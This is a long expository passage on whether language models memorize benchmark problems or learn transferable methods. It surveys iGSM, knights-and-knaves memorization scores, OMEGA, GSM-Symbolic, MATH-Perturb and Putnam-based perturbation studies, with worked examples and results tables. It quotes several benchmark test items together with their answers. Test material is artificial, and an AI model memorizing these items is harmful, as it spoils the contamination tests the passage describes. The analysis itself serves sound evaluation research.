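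The theorem establishes transfer within a template. It can't extend to new templates, because the labels in a template task are arbitrary. Neither a model nor a person who has learned the labels of ααα and αβα can work out the label of ααβ from them.

The theorem doesn't cover even the 4-and-7 question, because it requires all strings from one template to share a label, and the answer to this question changes from 401 to 322 when the numbers change. It does cover a word problem like "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", where the answer is 5 whatever α, β and γ stand for. Substitution maps also treat numbers only as names, so the definition can't express that 6 and 10 have a common factor while 4 and 7 don't. That common factor is why multiplying the divisors gives the wrong answer for 6 and 10.

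The same work also studies tasks whose answers are symbols, such as predicting what a program prints when it outputs a variable's value. On these tasks, transformers that represent each symbol by a very long list of numbers fail on unseen symbols, even when they only have to copy the input. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that adding one trainable number to each attention head (a part of the network that relates positions in the text) fixes this in their idealized setting. A model's ability to handle new names can therefore depend on details of its design as well as on its training data.

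### New templates built from familiar steps

Transfer between templates can be tested only if the templates share a rule from which the new answers follow. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, a generator of such problems in the style of GSM8K. It generates a random graph of which quantities depend on which, then writes one sentence for each stated quantity, in random order.

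Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, who reran the experiment, give a small example. Reworded, the problem states that:

- each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees;
- each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine);
- each estuary has 2 walruses;
- each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

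The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. To keep the numbers small, the generator replaces every result by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. That makes 21 + 18 = 39 organs per manatee, which becomes 16, and 21 × 16 = 336 organs in the marsh, which becomes 14. The walruses are irrelevant to the answer. The problem never says that glands and ilea are both organs, so the model has to learn this from many problems.

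Ye and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, only on generated problems. One set of models trained on problems whose solutions take up to 15 operations and was tested on problems that take up to 23. Another set trained on problems that take up to 21 operations and was tested on problems that take up to 32.

They kept test templates out of training by splitting the problems by template. To extract a solution's template, they replaced every number with 0, renamed the variables in order of appearance, and kept only whether each quantity was stated or implied. A hash function then turned each template into a number, always the same one for the same template. Problems whose number left a remainder below 17 when divided by 23 went into training, and the rest went into the test. About three quarters of templates therefore belong to training, and no template belongs to both sets.

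The model could not have memorized all the templates. Ye and colleagues estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion with 21, while the smallest standard GPT-2 has about 100 million parameters. Training also covers too few problems. Puduppully and colleagues describe a training recipe of 100,000 steps with 512 problems each, or about 51 million problems. Even if every problem had 15 operations and a different template, they would cover less than 1% of the 7 billion.

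The table gives results, in percent, for models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. "Fully correct" means that the answer is right and every step is valid.

| Operations | Fully correct, Ye and colleagues | Fully correct, Puduppully and colleagues | Right answer, Puduppully and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| 20 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| 21 | 87.9 | 68.1 | 77.8 |
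| 22 | 84.0 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| 23 | 76.8 | 39.7 | 58.0 |

The result at 15 operations rules out the explanation that the model had stored a procedure for each template. The results on longer problems are even harder to explain that way, because no training solution was that long. In the other set, a model trained on problems with up to 21 operations still solved about 84% of problems with 32 operations.

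A new template in iGSM is less new than it sounds, though, because every solution is a chain of the same few kinds of sentence, each of which names a quantity and computes it from earlier ones. A new template arranges these sentences in a new order. And because the hash function divides templates between training and test at random, many test templates must differ from a training template in only one step. The models learned to compute each quantity after the ones it depends on, which is a technique, but they practised it millions of times in one fixed style of English. In that respect the result resembles the gain on unseen MuSR mysteries, which came from the same generator as the training stories.

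The 2026 rerun confirms the result at the trained length but weakens the one on longer problems. At 23 operations, 39.7% of solutions are fully correct, compared with 76.8% originally, and doubling the training raised this only to 41.3%. Two runs with the same recipe differed by about ten points in right answers at this length, but random variation would have to be larger still to explain the gap. Some of the learned skill still transfers to longer problems, since a model can't write a valid solution with 23 operations by guessing.

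The rerun also produced many right answers with wrong steps, all of which would have received full marks on an ordinary benchmark. The share of right answers that came with an invalid solution rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. In the manatee problem, for example, manatees per marsh and glands per manatee both number 21, so a solution that adds the wrong one to the 18 ilea still arrives at 16. In other cases the model got a quantity wrong and later multiplied it by zero. Nearly half of the invalid solutions were so garbled that the checking program couldn't read them or follow their references.

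A high average score on fresh problems can also hide a model's near-inability to solve the long ones. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on solutions that belonged to unrelated problems. It learned to write irrelevant solutions, yet still answered 82% of fresh test problems in the trained range correctly. Nearly half of those problems had four operations or fewer, and it solved almost all of them. It solved only 20% of problems with 15 operations, and 16 to 17% of longer ones, barely more than the roughly 15% it would have got by always answering 0.

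Even the person who writes a problem generator can overlook a shortcut in its problems. Ye and colleagues noticed that their models computed only the quantities that the question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. But every training question asks about the quantity at the end of the chain, so a model that always computes towards the end will look as if it had planned. When Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of a problem and asked about another quantity, the share of correct answers with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more distractions. Most of the unneeded steps were on the chain leading to the original question. The effect is small, and accuracy was still nearly 87% on problems generated with 20 operations. Still, the habit resembles multiplying the divisors, because the training data contained no examples where either habit fails.

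All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending their results to such systems. They mention GSM-Infinite, a 2025 benchmark that tests large ready-made models on similar problems. Accuracy there also falls as the number of operations grows.

### Memorization and new skill in the same model

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a model with ordinary web training practises on a small set of problems and memorizes it, a question that experiments on models trained from scratch don't answer. It uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which.

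Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight and his statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight. So Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knight," he can't be a knave, because then Ann would be a knight and his statement would be true. So Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave. A model that answers from memory of the original puzzle will get the altered one wrong.

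Xie and colleagues base a memorization score on such changes:

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a change. The product is the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. The following numbers are invented to show how the score behaves for 1,000 training puzzles:

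| | Solved | Still solved after a change | CR | 1 − CR | LiMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 400 | 160 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Late in training | 900 | 540 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The memorization score has gone up because the model now solves 360 puzzles only in their original form, up from 240. But the number it solves in both forms has more than tripled, and when it can solve a puzzle, it is now more likely to solve the changed version too. Anyone who looked only at the memorization score would wrongly conclude that training had made the model worse at reasoning.

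Xie and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini separately for each number of people, mostly on 1,000 puzzles, and tested them on puzzles outside the training set. On the hardest training puzzles, with eight people, the score reached about 0.5. As training continued, Llama3-8B's score on the training puzzles rose, but of the puzzles it solved, it failed a smaller share after they were changed. Accuracy on unseen puzzles also rose. Training on puzzles with one number of people improved results with most other numbers too, which stored answers can't explain.

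The models learned even without worked steps. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. This matters for the dispute over contamination because people often treat evidence that a model has memorized its training problems as evidence that it learned nothing else.

One experiment in the study is harder to interpret, because Llama3-8B improved on unseen puzzles even when every training answer was wrong. Xie and colleagues made each wrong answer by switching a random number of people from knight to knave or the reverse, and they suggest that the model learned from the roles that were still correct. They may be right, but if every number of switches was equally likely, an answer for five people had on average only two correct roles, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Practice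 with the answer format could also explain the improvement. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, did not improve on five-person puzzles when every training answer was wrong, but did when at most half were.

The score has a weakness because it counts every failure after a change as memorization. A model that has memorized nothing and solves any puzzle with a probability of 0.7 would solve 70% of the originals, then fail on 30% of those it solved once they were changed, so its score would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The score on training puzzles therefore means little without the score on unseen ones. Xie and colleagues report both, and the score was generally higher on training puzzles.

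The kind of change also affects the score. Renaming the people or reordering the statements lowered accuracy less than altering what someone said, so the models handled new fillings of a template better than a new logical structure. The exception was a change of wording that made knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, this part of the score mostly reflects how ordinary English uses the word "knight", not memorized puzzles.

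An earlier experiment on addition had the same problem. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, combined 1,000 pairs of numbers with seven wordings of the request to add them. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 7B did much better with "Find the sum of" than with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values", although the sums were the same. After fine-tuning on 700 of the pairs, it sometimes scored higher on new pairs in an easy wording than on pairs it had trained on in a hard one. A score can therefore drop after rewording because the new wording is harder, and an easier wording can hide contamination.

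Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also compared training on four wordings of each sum with training on one wording repeated four times. The model averaged 61.4% on the three remaining wordings after the varied training and 71.0% after the repetitive training. This contrasts with the MBPP experiment, where varied duplicates seemed to transfer better than exact copies. But there is little to learn from different wordings of a request to add two numbers, and the addition study used one old model and a single pass through the data.

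### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Knights-and-knaves puzzles with more people can still be solved with the same technique. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on problems for which a single familiar technique is not enough. It uses 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic, and distinguishes three kinds of generalization. Exploratory generalization applies a familiar method to a more complex problem of the same type. Compositional generalization combines two methods that the model has practised separately. Transformative generalization requires a new method because the familiar one fails or becomes unmanageable.

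| Kind | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a regular 12-sided figure |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words one can form from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each |

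The polynomial problem uses x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is the common factor, x² + 1. The solver needs the idea of a common factor from one exercise and the skill of factoring polynomials from the other.

The word problems are closer to the counting question about 3 and 5. One can solve the practice problem by cases, according to how many c's the word contains. Three c's give 40 words, two give 60 and one gives 30, for a total of 130. For a general n, the number of cases grows with n. It is much easier to ignore the limit on copies, which gives 3ⁿ words, and then subtract the three words that use one letter n times. This leaves 3ⁿ − 3 words, or 240 for n = 5. Subtracting the words that break the limit is the idea behind inclusion-exclusion, and one can solve the practice problem without it.

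Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems for each setting. The model improved greatly on problems like those it had practised, but its gains on the test problems depended on the kind of generalization required.

For exploratory generalization, the gains were often large. The model was trained on the two lowest levels of complexity and tested on the third. On logic-grid puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 61 points at the trained levels and 53 at the harder one. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the trained levels and 8 at the harder one. The gains also disappeared as problems became harder. On highest-common-factor problems, training raised the score at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but the score at level 5 stayed at 3% even when training included level 4.

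Combining skills was harder. The gain on combined problems was mostly about 6 points or less, and there was none for problems that combine common factors with polynomial roots. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the practised skills in these two settings with a related one, the gain shrank considerably, which is good evidence that it came from the particular skills and not from general practice. It is less clear that the model failed to combine skills it had mastered. After training, it solved only 22% of pattern-matching problems, for example, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better on problems that also require another skill.

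Training produced almost no transformative generalization. Scores on most test sets stayed near zero. One rose by 10 points, but Sun and colleagues read the solutions and found that the model was still using the old method and succeeding on the simplest cases. On matrix problems, training raised the model's score by 56 points on the practised type but lowered it by 30 points, from 70%, on problems that needed a different approach. The model had apparently been able to solve many of those problems another way before training led it to use the rewarded method instead.

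OMEGA controls which methods a model is trained on during reinforcement learning, but not which ones appeared in its earlier training data. Qwen2.5's 70% score before reinforcement learning suggests that it had already learned the "new" method from that data. A success on a transformative problem could therefore mean that the model devised a method or that it reused one it had already learned.

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on their problems, without further training. All four did well on simple versions, but their scores fell towards zero as complexity increased. These models were among the best of early 2025 but are now several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence of what current models can't do.

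### What carries over to real problems

Successes in these experiments support broader conclusions than failures do. If a small model trained from scratch can solve problems on templates it has never seen, then practice on templated problems can teach more than the templates, and language models can do more than fill in stored solutions. A failure proves less, because it may be due to the model's size, its design or the amount of practice. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, for example, a network with 20 layers solved 87% of the problems with 32 operations. A network with 4 wider layers, about twice as large overall and trained on the same kind of data, solved 27%. Someone who saw only the second result might have blamed memorization rather than the network's design.

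The age of the models matters for the same reason. In Xie and colleagues' tests without fine-tuning, most models solved no more than 11% of eight-person puzzles, while OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, solved 86%. The finding that memorization and skill grew together comes from fine-tuning two models from 2024, and the figures from OMEGA's training experiments come from small Qwen models. New experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are in 2026 models.

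The amount and variety of practice is a bigger obstacle. An iGSM model trains on tens of millions of problems whose structure and numbers vary at random. The web might contain a few dozen versions of a particular contest problem, and people choose their numbers for convenience. The divisibility problems from GMAT Club, NRICH and Project Euler, for instance, all avoid common factors. Such data has low diversity in the theorem's sense, so the theorem guarantees very little. A model would probably learn a narrower procedure from it than from a generator's output. But a large model has already learned related concepts from the rest of its training, such as what a common factor is, so it may need far fewer examples than a model trained from scratch.

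Real problems also don't come with a list of templates. A few lines of code can decide whether two iGSM solutions have the same template, but no program can settle whether the Project Euler problem has the same template as the counting question. The iGSM results are convincing because the test templates were kept out of training, and researchers can't separate web data this way for a benchmark like the AIME. They can, however, alter real problems themselves, as Xie and colleagues did with their puzzles, although they then have to check each new answer and judge whether the altered problem is as hard as the original.

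## Altering test problems to see whether success survives

Researchers can change a test problem and see whether a model still solves it. They call the change a perturbation. The method needs no access to the training data and works on any published benchmark, so outsiders can use it. A drop in accuracy can mean different things depending on what the researchers changed.

### Four ways to alter the counting question

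| Alteration | Altered question | Correct answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Among the first thousand positive whole numbers, how many are multiples of 3 or of 5 but not of both? | 401 | None in particular |
| New numbers | The original question with 4 and 7 | 322 | 401 |
| Irrelevant clause | Maya writes the integers from 1 to 1000 on cards, 20 of which are slightly bent. How many of the integers are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5? | 401 | 381 |
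| A change that defeats the usual method | The original question with 6 and 10 | 200 | 234 |

A model that fails after rewording probably depended on the original wording. Passing proves little, because the answer is still 401 and a model that recognizes the question can recall it. A model that answers 381 has subtracted the bent cards, perhaps because school problems rarely include a number that the solver should ignore. Changing the divisors to 4 and 7 detects only a stored answer, while changing them to 6 and 10 also detects the shortcut of multiplying the divisors.

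For a solver who uses the least common multiple, though, 6 and 10 are just new numbers. Whether an alteration defeats a solver's method depends on what that method is, and the tester has to guess. Asking how many integers from 1 to 1000 *contain* exactly one of the *digits* 3 and 5 defeats both methods. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, 9³ = 729 have no 5 and 8³ = 512 have neither digit, so 217 have a 3 but no 5. Another 217 have a 5 but no 3, so the answer is 434. A model that still divides 1000 by 3 and by 5 will answer 401.

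A drop in accuracy also mixes recall with difficulty. Suppose, as before, that a model recalls a share r of the original answers and can solve a share s of the rest. If it recalls none of the altered answers and can solve a share s′ of the altered problems, then

drop = r × (1 − s) + (s − s′)

The first term comes from recall and the second from any difference in difficulty. A model with r = 0.4 and s = 0.5 scores 20 points lower on altered problems that are equally hard. A model that recalls nothing also scores 20 points lower if it can solve 70% of the originals but only 50% of the altered problems. A strong model with r = 0.4 and s = 0.95 scores only 2 points lower on equally hard altered problems, although it has memorized as much as the first model.

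A more drastic alteration changes the rules of arithmetic. A tester could announce that + means multiplication and ask for 3 + 5, making the correct answer 15 instead of 8. But a model that answers 8 hasn't necessarily memorized a test item, since 8 is the right answer almost everywhere else. The knights-and-knaves puzzles in which knights lie had the same problem.

### New numbers in school word problems

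The best-known study of this kind is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2024 or earlier. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates, with conditions such as that a division must come out whole. A program filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models on these and on harder versions with extra clauses. Some results, in percent:

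| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

(Some other rows of the published table look like copying errors. Two versions of Llama 3 8B, for instance, have identical scores on the altered questions despite scoring 61 and 74 on the originals.)

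Changing only the names in the problems affected scores less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had trained on GSM8K's test questions, and hypothesized that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

The column for questions with two added clauses adds little to that case, because those questions take more steps and we would expect any imperfect solver to do worse on them. One original question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. The version with two added clauses has a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the answer is (6 + 7.50 + 10.50) × 0.75 = $18.

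Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized the variation between sets. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Some of that variation is unavoidable. If a model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma2-9B's reported standard deviation is only 3. But Gemma2-9B must solve some versions of a template and fail others, because a model that always solved some templates and always failed the rest would get the same score on every set. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary like this, but they give no figures for pupils.

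In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov challenged the statistical evidence for these drops. The original significance test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact and checked whether the 50 new scores differed from it. But a score from 100 questions is uncertain. Gemma2-27b-it's 92% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so its drop of 3.7 points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that extensive testing would add little to their main point, but conceded that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

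Most models scored lower on the altered questions, but this doesn't answer the objection, because all 25 took the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their altered versions, every model's score would drop.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all of them open, with a better-suited analysis. In outline,

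log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × V + u

where V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and u is a separate adjustment for each template. The adjustment matters because an original and its 50 versions tend to be easy or hard together. Long division, say, is hard in all 51. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. That is still more than the one or so that chance would be expected to produce in 20 tests, so the analysis leaves room for a real effect in some small models.

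But memorization may not be the cause, because the altered questions contain larger numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues add up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The counting question contains 1, 1000, 3 and 5, which gives 0 + 3 + 0.48 + 0.70 = 4.18. Replacing 3 and 5 with 6 and 10 raises the total to 4.78. When they adjusted for this total, half of the significant effects disappeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this problem and found that two of the models they tested could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But a model that can add two numbers in isolation may still make mistakes when it has to keep track of them through a word problem.

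Each model had seen eight worked examples before every question. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote those examples in four other ways, five of the eight models no longer had a significant drop with any of the new formats. In two of the formats, the model writes a short program and a computer does the arithmetic. The cause remains unclear because a new format could narrow the gap either by helping a model with the altered questions or by disrupting its recall of the original solutions.

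### Clauses that should make no difference

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing the stronger models eight solved versions of the same question without the clause made little difference.

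Other clauses are less clear. One question asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer of $60 ignores the donation, while o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well wonder why the question mentions the donation.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, hadn't released its irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. Across all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. It kept, for example, a clause about a discount on orders of 50 or more in a question where the customer buys fewer. It rejected one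 saying that a reviewer later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from chance.

The models tested included the 2024 release of GPT-4o, and its drop disappeared too. This suggests that the clauses, rather than progress in the models, were the main cause. However, at an accuracy near 95%, a score on 117 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could miss a drop of 3 or 4 points. A language model that decides which clauses are ambiguous may also reject exactly those that mislead language models. The drops remained indistinguishable from zero when a second auditor, Claude Opus, kept about three times as many clauses, but Claude Opus is also a language model.

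The kiwi question has only one reasonable reading, since small kiwis still count as kiwis. A solver can get it wrong by assuming that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. That assumption is a sensible guess about what the questioner wants, and a model could also pick it up as a habit from thousands of textbook problems.

### A small change that defeats the usual method

None of these alterations requires a new method of solution. MATH-Perturb, the source of the round-table problem, was designed to require one. Huang and colleagues started from 279 problems of the highest difficulty level in MATH, a set of American competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each:

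- a simple version, which the original method still solves;
- a hard version, which it doesn't.

Both versions had to stay as close as possible to the original text but have a different answer. For the simple version, the students mostly changed numbers. For the hard version, they might raise the degree of a polynomial, remove a symmetry, or make a number so large that trying every case no longer works. A second student checked each answer, and the team rechecked every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from theirs. The hard versions resemble the originals almost as closely as the simple ones do. When a program searched the 279 originals for the text closest in meaning to a hard version, it nearly always ranked the right original first.

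One original asks for all integers n such that

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2

If n is even, both terms are equal and the difference is 0. If n = 2m + 1, the difference is (m² + m) − m² = m, so m = 2 and n = 5. The hard version asks for the *smallest* integer n such that

⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2

Splitting into even and odd cases no longer helps. A solver has to consider remainders after division by 3, and the difference no longer simplifies to m. For n = 3k + 1, the difference is 2k/3 + 1/9, rounded down, which equals 2 when k is 3 or 4, so n is 10 or 13. The other remainders give no solutions, so the answer is 10.

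In 20 attempts, o1-mini answered correctly 15 times. The other five times it gave both 10 and 13, as if the question still asked for all solutions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to memory of the original problem. They may be right, but questions of this sort usually ask for all solutions, so the error could also come from training on similar problems.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 18 models:

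| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Most models lost little or nothing on the simple versions, and with 279 problems a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Every model did much worse on the hard versions. But Huang and colleagues say the hard versions require more difficult mathematics, so the size of this drop doesn't measure memorization. The study didn't include equally hard problems without a familiar original, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from difficulty alone.

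The results allow a better comparison because MATH has two parts, one that developers may use for training and one that they should keep for testing. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from the training part and 115 from the test part. If training on a problem helps a model solve altered versions of it, the model should do better on versions of training problems than on versions of test problems. The differences below, in percentage points, follow from the accuracies Huang and colleagues report for each part.

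| Model | Lead on originals from the training part | Lead on their simple versions | Lead on their hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 27.1 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 18.2 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 16.3 | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 |

MetaMath's 27-point lead disappeared when the numbers changed, as we would expect if it had memorized the answers. Mathstral kept most of its lead on the simple versions but lost most of it on the hard ones, as we would expect if it had learned procedures. The other two small models fall in between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on the training part, so those problems don't seem to be inherently easier.

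Each lead has a standard error of about 5 points where accuracy is moderate, so no single lead is strong evidence. Low scores on the hard versions also limit how large a lead can be. Still, the comparison avoids the main objection to perturbation tests, because the altered training and test problems went through the same process and should be about equally hard.

### Procedures without their conditions of use

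Huang and colleagues also looked at problems where a model had solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one, and compared the solutions. Some errors were ordinary slips in algebra or missed cases. In others, the model applied the original method to a problem it no longer fitted, or assumed a condition that the new problem had dropped. By their count, this second kind made up 40% of the errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each figure is based on only 20 errors, so the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

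The steps of a procedure give the right answer only under certain conditions. A model that always multiplies the divisors has learned the steps but not the condition that the divisors have no common factor.

The model worked out its answer of 234 for 6 and 10 from the new numbers rather than recalling it. But it hasn't mastered the method, because mastery includes knowing when the method applies. It would still get full marks on a benchmark whose problems all meet the condition.

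The recorded answers support the same interpretation. If the models had been reciting, many of their wrong answers on the hard versions would have matched the original answers. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers did, and for most models the share was below 10%. Even those matches were rarely recitation. Only one full response, from Gemma 2 9B, was identical to the model's response to the original problem.

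People make the same kind of mistake, as the GMAT Club learners did with their overlaps, so it doesn't show that language models learn differently from people. A score on familiar problems can hide such mistakes in both.

Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple versions and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. o1-mini's score on the hard versions did not change, because it solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved.

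They conclude that models both learn from the example and are misled by it. Those numbers probably overstate how much it misleads them, because a model's answers can vary between attempts even without the example, as Claude's did on the round-table problem. For nearly every model, the original problem helped more on the hard versions than a random problem from the same field did. A procedure from a similar problem can therefore be useful even when it doesn't fit exactly.

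### Renamed variables and reworded contest problems

The Putnam Competition, an annual contest for university students, offers a harder test. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, collected 1,051 of its problems from 1938 to 2024 and made five versions of each, for a benchmark that they call PutnamGAP. Four versions only rename the variables:

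- with a long descriptive phrase;
- with a few unrelated nouns;
- with a misleading mathematical term;
- with a random string of characters.

The fifth changes the numbers and the setting but keeps the main steps of the solution. They tested 18 models. Accuracy in percent for five of them, with the original scores worked out from the reported drops where necessary:

| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Random strings | New numbers |
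|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

When the problems' variables were renamed to random strings, o3's score fell by 4.7 points, but it rose by 1.3 with descriptive names. The study's summary reports the drop without mentioning that it applies only to random strings. Part of the drop may come from copying errors, since random strings are awkward to copy through a long proof.

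Changing the numbers lowered the stronger models' scores by 12 to 15 points. Similar drops can imply very different amounts of recall. If the new versions are exactly as hard as the originals, then s = s′ in the formula above, and r = drop / (1 − s). That gives 12.9 / 61.4, or about 21% of the problems, for o3 and 14.9 / 36.5, or about 41%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures depend on the assumption of equal difficulty, which is doubtful here because people who set contest problems choose numbers that make a solution work out neatly, and new numbers can spoil that.

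Some altered problems may also be defective. A language model, o3, wrote and repeatedly reviewed the new versions, and Hao and colleagues then checked a tenth of them and found no substantive errors. Most of the problems ask for proofs, which another language model graded against a reference solution. This grading is another source of error, especially if the grader favours proofs that follow the reference.

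Rewording a problem should be safer, since the answer stays the same. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, had language models write four new versions of each of 130 contest problems, with new stories and variable names but the same numbers. They then checked the versions by hand. Of the 34 models they tested, 28 did worse on the new versions.

The study describes the drops for smaller models as severe, at 9 to 11%. Only two models fell that far, and both have about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B fell by 11.5 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 9.6. Some other small models improved, including the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, which gained 3.2 points. GPT-5 went from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference of one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. Several of the drops between these extremes are also too small to distinguish from chance. For example,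 Claude Opus fell by 3.3 points, while a score of 75% on 130 problems has a standard error of almost 4 points.

The study's main example shows how easily a rewording goes wrong. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and they are paid per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs, or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali:

(16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x), so x = 5

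In the new version Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of *her first editions* to *his signed copies* would be the same if she acquired 4y more first editions, or if Bob gave her y of his signed copies. But receiving signed copies doesn't give Alice more first editions. Read literally, the equation is

(16 + 4y) / 12 = 16 / (12 − y), so y = 8

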